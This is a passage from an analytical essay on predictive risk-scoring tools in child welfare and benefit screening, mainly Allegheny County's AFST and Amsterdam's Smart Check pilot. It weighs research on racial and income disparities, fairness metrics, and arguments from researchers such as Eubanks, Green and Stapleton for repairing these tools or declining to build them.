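A smaller gap could come from worse decisions for everyone, so they also counted mistakes. They counted a false negative when staff screened out a report and a child went into foster care within six months. False negatives fell from 1.50% to 1.17% of all reports for white children and from 3.02% to 2.70% for Black children. Investigations that substantiated no allegation fell by 18% in both groups. Investigations not followed by foster care also became rarer overall, but more common at the highest scores. Whether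 those extra investigations were good or bad depends again on what an investigation does for a family.

Two of the study's three authors, Rhema Vaithianathan and Emily Putnam-Hornstein, built the tool under contract, still work with the county on other projects, and have interests in a data consultancy. They disclose all this, and the study appeared in the *Journal of Policy Analysis and Management* after review. These ties are a reason to examine the study's assumptions closely, and one assumption looks weak. The three authors write that, to the best of their knowledge, the timing of the launch was not related to other changes in how the county screened reports. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince list several changes that came in with the tool. The county had required a preliminary home visit, called a field screen, for reports involving any child under seven. It lowered that age to four and added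 new conditions that made a visit compulsory. Dare and Gambrill had cited research by the tool's developers suggesting that such visits reduced racial disparities, so the new rules could have widened or narrowed the racial gap. But they would not easily explain why the improvement was concentrated at the highest scores, so it seems likely that the tool caused a good part of it.

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) compared workers' actual decisions with a hypothetical policy of following the score alone, and found that the workers reduced the racial disparities that the score would have produced. According to an Associated Press story republished by the Pulitzer Center, if the tool had screened in a similar share of calls by itself, it would have recommended investigating two-thirds of the Black children reported and about half of the others. The county disputed the story, and its website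 also carries a response from the researchers to inaccuracies in it.

This doesn't contradict Rittenhouse and colleagues, who compared staff who had the score with staff who did not. Cheng and colleagues compared staff who had the score with the score alone. They could both be right if the score prevents some staff mistakes and staff catch some mistakes in the score. Work by De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020), as summarised by Rittenhouse and colleagues, also suggests that staff catch mistakes. When a technical glitch gave screeners some wrong scores, they were less likely to follow those scores. The county doesn't use the score alone, so Cheng and colleagues' comparison doesn't count against current practice, but it does support Eubanks's warning against taking discretion away from screeners.

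Gerchick and colleagues (2023) audited the design and found workable versions of the tool with less disparate effects. Even an ordinary design choice could affect the disparity. The tool counts only a household's highest score, so a family with four children has four chances to produce a high one, and reports involving Black children tend to list more children. The findings support the case for technical fixes, because they suggest that the county could reduce a disparity and keep the tool. They are also awkward for the county, which had chosen the more unequal version.

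### Race and poverty

All of this research on Allegheny County mainly measures disparities by race. Eubanks cares about race too, and a finding that the tool narrowed the racial gap answers one of her fears directly. But her main charge is that the tool exposes poor and working-class families to more scrutiny, and a tool could close the gap by race while widening the gap by income. In this invented example, each group is the subject of 100 reports:

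| Invented figures | Investigated before | Investigated after |
|---|---|---|
| Poor Black families | 60 | 60 |
| Better-off Black families | 40 | 20 |
| Poor white families | 40 | 60 |
| Better-off white families | 20 | 20 |
| Gap between Black and white families | 20 points | 0 points |
| Gap between poor and better-off families | 20 points | 40 points |

Nobody has shown that this happened in Allegheny County, but part of the pattern is plausible. Rittenhouse and colleagues think the tool disproportionately added white children at high risk of removal to the investigators' caseload, but they don't report how many of them were poor. Eiermann, in *Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact*, complains that most research on such tools covers single jurisdictions in criminal justice, and that it is largely uncertain whether the results hold elsewhere. Other researchers cite Eiermann's own study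 as evidence that risk scoring increases surveillance of low-income families. The county has the records to settle the question for its own tool, and a study by income would be more useful now than another by race.

The best experimental evidence comes from a preregistered trial in Colorado. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) randomised child-protection workers' access to a different tool's scores. Injury-related hospitalisations fell by 29% among the children whose workers could see the score. Hospital injury records don't depend on a caseworker's opinion of the parents, so this result avoids many of the problems with agency data. The results suggest that the score left workers free to concentrate on other important parts of an allegation. The trial is part of a wider research programme led by Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein. Only 4% of the children involved with the agency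 were Black, so the trial provides little evidence about race in Pittsburgh.

If the Colorado result holds up elsewhere, it seriously challenges the view that these tools only punish, because better screening could protect children, including poor children. Eubanks could still object that their parents should not have to accept this surveillance in return, but she would have to weigh that objection against children's injuries.

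### What the score predicts

The county has changed how it describes the score. On an older page, it said that a higher score meant a greater chance of "future out-of-home placement" and that the score predicted future involvement with the child-welfare system. On its current page, Allegheny County DHS refers to "harm" instead. But in 2026, Rittenhouse and colleagues, including the two academics who led the tool's development, still described the predicted outcome as a court-ordered removal.

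The older wording is more accurate. A parent who hears that a child has a high chance of "harm" will think of injury or abuse, but the model predicts what a court will do. Court action and abuse or injury often go together, and a judge's order is probably a better sign of danger than a neighbour's phone call. But a child may suffer abuse that nobody discovers, and a court may remove a child partly because the family has nowhere decent to live.

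The same problem affects the research. When Rittenhouse and colleagues treat foster care as the sign of a missed case, they assume that courts remove only children who have actually been maltreated. They admit in a note that removal decisions can be mistaken or biased, but argue that the tool is unlikely to have changed how often this happens. That is a reasonable defence of their before-and-after comparison, particularly as investigators never see the score, but it doesn't answer Eubanks's objection that the mistakes were there all along and the model learned from them.

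### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam ran a more direct test of whether careful engineering can make a welfare model fair. In 2019 the city began work on Smart Check, a model to flag benefit applications that should be investigated for errors or fraud. The city later gave several versions of the model to Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, whose investigation appears in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

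The officials had decent reasons for wanting a model. Until 2007 the city had visited every applicant at home, and more than half of its recent investigations of applications had found no wrongdoing. They hoped to investigate fewer people and choose them better. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality, age and postal code. Its developers chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect, and trained it on about 3,400 past investigations. They measured fairness by whether different groups faced similar rates of wrongful investigation.

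In the first test, in May 2022, the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do, and found that they had the opposite bias, more often wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women.

To correct the model, the developers gave less weight in training to past cases of non-Western applicants who had made significant errors, and more weight to such cases among Western applicants. This weakened the link the model had learned. Dutch and non-Dutch applicants became equally likely to be wrongly flagged, and accuracy improved by 20% in internal tests.

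In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications, with a caseworker reviewing each one separately. The model flagged more people for investigation than before and was no better than the caseworkers at finding the applications that needed it. Bias also returned in the other direction, with the model now more often wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women. The journalists also found a bias against applicants with children, which the city had not looked for.

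Members of the team wanted about another year to improve it, but in late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the council he was ending the pilot. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify a model with "enormous bias". The *Researchworthiness* entry in the Algorithm Register, a Dutch government list of public algorithms, gives September 2023 as the end date. The city put the cost at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultants Deloitte.

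Dare and Gambrill had proposed testing such a tool against unaided staff, and when the city did this with Smart Check, it performed no better. The pilot also showed that a fairness correction made on old data guarantees little about how a tool will treat new applicants. But one failed pilot can't show that another year of work would have failed too, and results from a fraud detector may not apply to a child-protection tool. The Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body that included benefit recipients, raised an objection closer to Eubanks's. In March 2022, before the first bias test, it had told the city to stop because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent and it thought scoring everyone was disproportionate. Better accuracy would not have met that objection. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who had advised the city, asked why it didn't build an algorithm to find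 people who were entitled to benefits but had not applied, much as Eubanks had suggested for the United States.

Discrimination continued after the pilot ended, because Amsterdam went back to relying on caseworkers whose decisions its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. The city promised a report on human bias in the process but had postponed it several times by the time the investigation came out.

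## How fairness and data-science researchers received her position

Most researchers who study algorithmic fairness accept Eubanks's point that public records cover poor families more fully than others, but they disagree about what to do next. Some keep improving the models, some want data scientists to choose and judge their projects differently, and some would not build tools like the AFST at all. Much of the argument has taken place at the annual ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), originally called FAT*. These groups overlap. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova, for example, worked with the AFST's developers on a 2018 paper about it and co-wrote a 2022 paper that opposes such tools altogether.

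### Improving the tools

Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues (2018) presented the AFST at FAT* in *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening*, a few weeks after *Automating Inequality* came out. They do not cite Eubanks, but early in the paper they raise her objection about uneven records and warn that a model using past investigations could make the bias worse.

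Some fairness and data-science researchers answer that people are biased too. A screener short of time may judge a family by its neighbourhood, or overreact to a recent case in which a child died. These researchers also cite research going back to the 1950s in which statistical models generally predicted better than experts.

Most of their own checks concern race. A model is calibrated by race if children with the same score are removed from home equally often, whatever their race. Among investigated children with the top score of 20, courts removed 50% of the Black children and 30% of the white children, so the score overstated the risk for white children compared with Black children. They address poverty only in a footnote, where they say that similar checks gave no strong indication of bias. This offers some reassurance that a given score means the same thing for poor and better-off families,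 but the checks treat removal as the true measure of risk, an assumption Eubanks disputes.

The paper comes closest to her argument in a thought experiment its authors call the oracle test. They consider which worries would remain if a machine predicted with perfect accuracy which children will go into foster care. Removal may still track real maltreatment better for some racial groups than for others, and a perfect prediction would not explain why a family is at risk or whether a visit would help. Eubanks also thinks that a flawless model could do harm, but the paper's examples do not address whether the agency should be scoring families. The team was already rebuilding the model to make it more accurate.

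They also found that they had overestimated the accuracy of the version in use, partly because siblings from the same report appeared in both the training data and the test data. They add that finding this sooner would not have affected whether the county launched the tool. The error may have been too small to matter, but they don't say how low the accuracy would have had to be for the county to cancel the launch.

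Fairness researchers had another problem to work on. A model usually can't satisfy every fairness metric at once, so someone has to decide which metrics matter more. In an invented example, courts will remove 100 of 1,000 children from their homes in one group and 200 of 1,000 in another. A model catches 60% of the removals in each group, and half of the children it flags in each group are later removed. It wrongly flags 60 of the other 900 children in the first group (6.7%) and 120 of the other 800 in the second (15%). A flag is equally reliable in both groups, but a child who would have stayed at home is more than twice as likely to be flagged in the second group.

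Cheng, Bullock and colleagues (2021), in *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems*, put that decision to parents and social workers. They cite *Automating Inequality* and fairly report that Eubanks considers such tools a fundamentally flawed approach to child welfare. They reply briefly that few people would argue against using every available resource to keep children safe, and that knowingly doing otherwise could be unethical.

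They then interviewed eight social-work students, five of whom had worked in the field, and four parents. Each spent about 90 minutes with an interactive display of synthetic cases based on the county's data. The researchers asked how a fair model should treat five characteristics, including the use of public assistance. In two-thirds of the answers, participants wanted equal error rates between groups. In 43% they wanted the model to label equal shares of each group high-risk, and in 42% they wanted it to ignore the characteristic. Participants rarely agreed about individual pairs of cases.

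This is a better way to choose a metric than leaving it to an engineer, but it doesn't answer the objection the researchers had just described. Participants could say that an algorithm made them uncomfortable, and the researchers planned to treat this as feedback that could help retrain it. The researchers recruited the parents through their own social media and parents' groups, and did not seek out families that an agency had investigated.

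Other writers made the general case for repairing algorithms. In *Want Less-Biased Decisions? Use Algorithms* (Harvard Business Review, 2018), Alex Miller argued that critics should compare software with the people it replaces. He cited studies of lending, hiring and bail in which the software did better, sometimes to the benefit of disadvantaged groups. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan compared two of his own studies in *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People* (New York Times, 2019). In the first, he and a colleague had to send out thousands of fictitious résumés to show that employers discriminated by race, and the finding suggested no obvious remedy. Years later, he and others examined software that chose patients for extra medical care. It used past spending as a stand-in for illness, and because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white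 ones, it underrated Black patients' needs. The team found this by analysing records and could largely correct it by predicting illness more directly.

Mullainathan is right that software is easier to inspect and change than an employer's habits. His example also suits technical fixes unusually well, because the programme was meant to give sick people more care. Once the score worked properly, more of the people who needed help got it. A corrected AFST would still be used to choose families for an investigation that many of them dread, so whether the correction helps them depends on which side is right in the dispute about investigations described earlier.

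### Changing what data scientists do

A week before the book came out, danah boyd, who founded the research institute Data & Society, called it the best ethnography she had read in years. In her review for Data & Society, she warned that anyone promising to save taxpayers money with these systems was lying, because agencies have to pay to maintain the software, audit it and train staff to use it. If it works, it also uncovers needs that cost more money to meet. She complained that agencies often buy the technology and leave no budget for acting on what it finds. Still, she thought public agencies could and should use such tools responsibly. Eubanks shares her worry about money, but boyd objects to how agencies deploy the tools, a problem that a large enough budget could in principle solve.

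Stephanie Wykstra, reviewing the book for Issues in Science and Technology, asked whether the AFST could ever be shown to be fairer and more accurate than human judgement alone, and whether Eubanks wanted particular changes or thought any algorithm in call screening was a bad idea. Wykstra found no clear answer in the Allegheny chapter. She concluded that Eubanks was mainly arguing that dividing up inadequate help more efficiently is no substitute for providing enough of it.

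This is a fair criticism. Eubanks's two questions for designers give grounds for rejecting the AFST no matter how accurate it is, but they give no guidance on what should happen if rejecting it leaves more children in danger.

Ben Green, who now teaches information and public policy at the University of Michigan, has tried to turn this kind of criticism into a method, starting from his own projects. He told Hendrix (2026), in *A Data Science Playbook for Social Justice*, that he spent the summer after college helping the city of Memphis predict which run-down properties needed investment. His team struggled to get data on the houses. The web platform it built stopped working soon after the handover because the city had nobody to maintain it. The city also could not afford to repair or demolish the properties.

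*Pour un réalisme algorithmique* (Guillaud, 2026), a French review of Green's new book, describes a later project in Boston that went better. The ambulance service wanted faster response times. Green found that many of the trips were for people who needed social services, including homeless people and people with drug or mental-health problems. These calls were concentrated in a few neighbourhoods and peaked in the late afternoon and early evening. He and the service proposed a dedicated team to answer them, rather than the more obvious data-science project of working out where to station the ambulances. The team gave those people better care and freed ambulances for emergencies. The city needed data analysis to see this, but it didn't need a predictive model.

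In *Data Science as Political Action*, first circulated in 2018, Green argued that data scientists take political sides whether they mean to or not. In his doctoral research on how people use algorithmic advice, he found that a model that scores well on accuracy and fairness can fail because its users misunderstand it or don't want it. In *Algorithmic Realism*, a paper for FAT* 2020, Green and the legal scholar Salomé Viljoen criticized the field's dominant way of thinking, which they called "algorithmic formalism". Formalists judge an algorithm by its mathematical properties and leave out the setting in which people will use it.

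Green's book, also called *Algorithmic Realism*, came out from MIT Press in October 2026. It is a manual for data scientists, and its alternative draws on the American pragmatists, philosophers such as William James and John Dewey who judged ideas by what follows from acting on them. In slides for a talk on the same material, Green, in *Algorithmic Realism*, sets out a longer workflow for a project:

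1. In problem scoping, the team identifies a bad situation, works out its causes and considers reforms. It then sets concrete goals and asks what data science could contribute, which may not be a prediction.
2. In model development, it prepares data, trains a model and evaluates the predictions. Formalists usually concentrate on this stage.
3. In implementation, it tries to foresee harms before launch, then measures what the system does in use and corrects it.

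A team now asks whether an algorithm would improve efforts to deal with a problem, rather than whether it could predict the problem. The team judges fairness by whether the system reduces social and material inequality.

Green agrees with Eubanks that a model can pass every fairness check and still do harm, and that data scientists should look at the institution before the data. Either of them could have recommended Boston's outreach team. But Green thinks the debate is at an impasse between formalists who incorporate criticism into their mathematics and critics who take systems apart, and he wants to give data scientists something to do. His publisher, in a description reproduced by the bookseller Adlibris (2026), promises a "renewed, but realistic, optimism" about the field.

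Green is more open than Eubanks to building such systems because he judges them mainly by their consequences. If a child-welfare score reduced injuries among poor children, as the Colorado trial suggests one can, he would count that heavily in its favour, though he would also ask how it affected inequality. The score could still fail Eubanks's test, since better-off parents would probably never accept such scrutiny. The drawback of Green's approach is that the decisive evidence arrives after launch, when families have already lived with the results, whereas asking Eubanks's questions can stop a project earlier.

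### Declining to build

By 2020 some fairness researchers were openly asking when a system should not be built at all. At that year's FAT* conference, Solon Barocas and four colleagues ran a session called "When Not to Design, Build, or Deploy". Barocas later wrote *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023) with Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan. The paper makes a general case against predictive optimisation, their term for using machine learning to predict what will happen to individuals and making decisions about them on that basis. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, then chose eight consequential systems to study closely, including the AFST.

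Wang and her co-authors raise objections that would apply even to an agency with no punitive history. A good prediction may not lead to a good decision, because knowing that a family is in trouble doesn't tell anyone what would help. The recorded outcome may be a poor measure of the harm that matters. People's lives are also hard to predict, and people subject to these systems often have no real way to contest the result. Redesign did not easily remove these problems in any of the eight cases the researchers examined. They want developers to bear the burden of proving that a system is not harmful, and they supply questions that the public can use to challenge it, but they don't conclude that every such system must go. Their position is similar to Eubanks's but easier to defend, because it doesn't depend on her reading of the poorhouse.

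The legal scholar Dorothy Roberts built on Eubanks's work in *Digitizing the Carceral State* (Harvard Law Review, 2019), a review of *Automating Inequality*. Roberts accepts much of Eubanks's account of how software manages the poor, and puts race and imprisonment at the centre of it. She treats welfare offices, foster care, police and prisons as parts of one system that controls Black communities in particular and uses the same kinds of data and risk scores throughout. She argues that prediction projects past discrimination forward and makes a more equal future harder to reach. Her later work calls for abolishing the child-welfare system. Eubanks doesn't go that far, since she accepts that the state must sometimes step in to protect a child.

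Few researchers had asked the people most affected by predictive tools in child welfare whether they wanted them. Stapleton, Lee and colleagues (2022) held seven online workshops with 35 people for *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare*, a FAccT paper that cites Eubanks. Most participants were caseworkers or parents affected by the system, and the majority were Black or Latina women in New York or California. The researchers worked independently of any agency. They spent ten minutes explaining how predictive risk models work, led an hour of discussion, and then asked everyone for ideas to change the models or child welfare itself.

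Of the 32 who answered a survey question, 19 disagreed that current models would lead to better outcomes, five agreed and eight were neutral. Only one participant trusted child-protection agencies to make unbiased decisions, while 26 did not. Caseworkers were often as critical as parents. One participant, who had grown up in foster care and now ran a private agency, said that if a family had six past cases, the child-protection agency had failed to help them six times.

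They proposed several alternatives that need little technology or none:

- Agencies could hire more carefully, train and pay workers better, reduce caseloads and let teams make decisions together.
- Legislators could change the rules on who must report suspected maltreatment, and repeal laws that participants thought harmed poor and Black families.
- Governments could give families the money they now spend on models and agency services.
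- Screeners could use paper-style checklists, though other participants said that workers already bend these to get the answer they want.
- Some participants wanted to abolish the child-welfare system.

Some participants did not want less data and suggested using records to evaluate agencies, or software to advise teachers and other mandatory reporters when not to call the hotline. Some also judged the child welfare system and the tool differently. One parent would reform the system but scrap the models, while two agency employees would dismantle the system but keep a role for the tools.

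Stapleton and colleagues conclude from this that agencies should not use predictive risk models at all. The workshops are good evidence that many affected people object to more than a badly chosen metric. They don't show how common that view is, because 13 participants were recruited through one organisation for affected parents and others through personal contacts. Only a few participants had been through foster care or adoption, and children could not take part, although these groups have the most to lose when a screener misses abuse.

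### What happens if an agency says no

The main argument against refusing a tool is that screeners must still decide what to do about each call, with whatever prejudice or tiredness the tool was meant to counter. Amsterdam, for example, returned to using caseworkers whose bias it had measured. Stapleton and colleagues recognise this argument in Dare and Gambrill's ethical review, which defends the AFST as better than the alternatives, and reply that the review considered too few of them. An agency could also spend the money on staff or families, or change the law.

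They are right that nobody should have to choose between a model and the status quo. But the money saved may be small. The AFST's $1.2 million comes to about $76 for each report the county received in 2017, excluding running costs. That would not house many families, so the proposal to give them money depends on winning a much larger budget. Better training and smaller caseloads are more direct alternatives to the model, but they also need testing and could be combined with it. One participant, who licensed facilities for a human-services department, thought that larger reforms were necessary but slow, and that a model with the right data could help in the meantime.

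The case for refusing a tool is stronger when the tool introduces decisions that nobody made before. Allegheny County now has a second predictive tool, Hello Baby, meant to guide preventive services. Several workshop participants liked the idea of using models to direct help, but others feared that the agency would begin to scrutinize families who had never come to its attention. Refusing a tool like this does not leave an older set of biased screening decisions in place, though some families may miss an offer of help.

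Organisations seldom withdraw an algorithm because of an ethical argument alone. In *The Fall of an Algorithm*, another FAccT paper, Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024) studied 40 campaigns against algorithms around the world, 24 of which had ended with at least one organisation giving the system up. The researchers chose well-documented disputes, so this is not a general success rate. A campaign usually begins when people discover that a system exists or is hurting someone. Critics investigate it, spread the word and force its owner to respond, and the owner decides whether to repair or drop it. The paper doesn't cite *Automating Inequality*, but it cites Eubanks's 2018 reply to Allegheny County in a passage on owners who answer critics with evidence of their own.

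Publicity had a large effect in Oregon, which had been piloting a child-maltreatment model for about four years when the Associated Press published its story on racial disparities in the Allegheny tool. One of the state's senators began asking questions, and within weeks Oregon dropped its model. Allegheny kept its tool, while Oregon moved to a standardised checklist of the kind that some of the workshop participants distrusted.

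Courts also forced withdrawals, but slowly. In Idaho, an algorithm cut people's home-care benefits, and their lawyers spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on experts before they got a settlement. Systems lasted longer than consumer products if the people they made decisions about didn't know of them, or if other parts of an agency depended on them. Missouri published its plan for a home-care algorithm, and legal-aid groups and researchers worked with nurses to estimate its effect on 1,200 patients before it could hurt anyone. Eubanks considers transparency insufficient, but it gives a system's opponents their best chance of stopping it in time.

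Dropping a system rarely undid its effects. Most owners did not revisit past decisions, and Oregon did not reopen the investigations it had closed. When cities cancelled contracts for the policing software PredPol, its maker renamed itself Geolitica and kept selling elsewhere.

The question of whether to build an algorithm at all is now familiar at FAccT, but it doesn't seem to be routine in the profession or in government. In 2024 Johnson and colleagues still described repair as the dominant response to algorithmic harm. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), one of whom helped to build the AFST, studied another child-protection model in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*. They report that agencies are increasingly deploying predictive algorithms, with limited evidence about their effects on practice. Green told Hendrix in October 2026 that formalism was still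 the typical way to teach and practise data science. His proposed changes include supervised work on real public problems, tougher peer review of social effects, and university jobs for people who study those effects.
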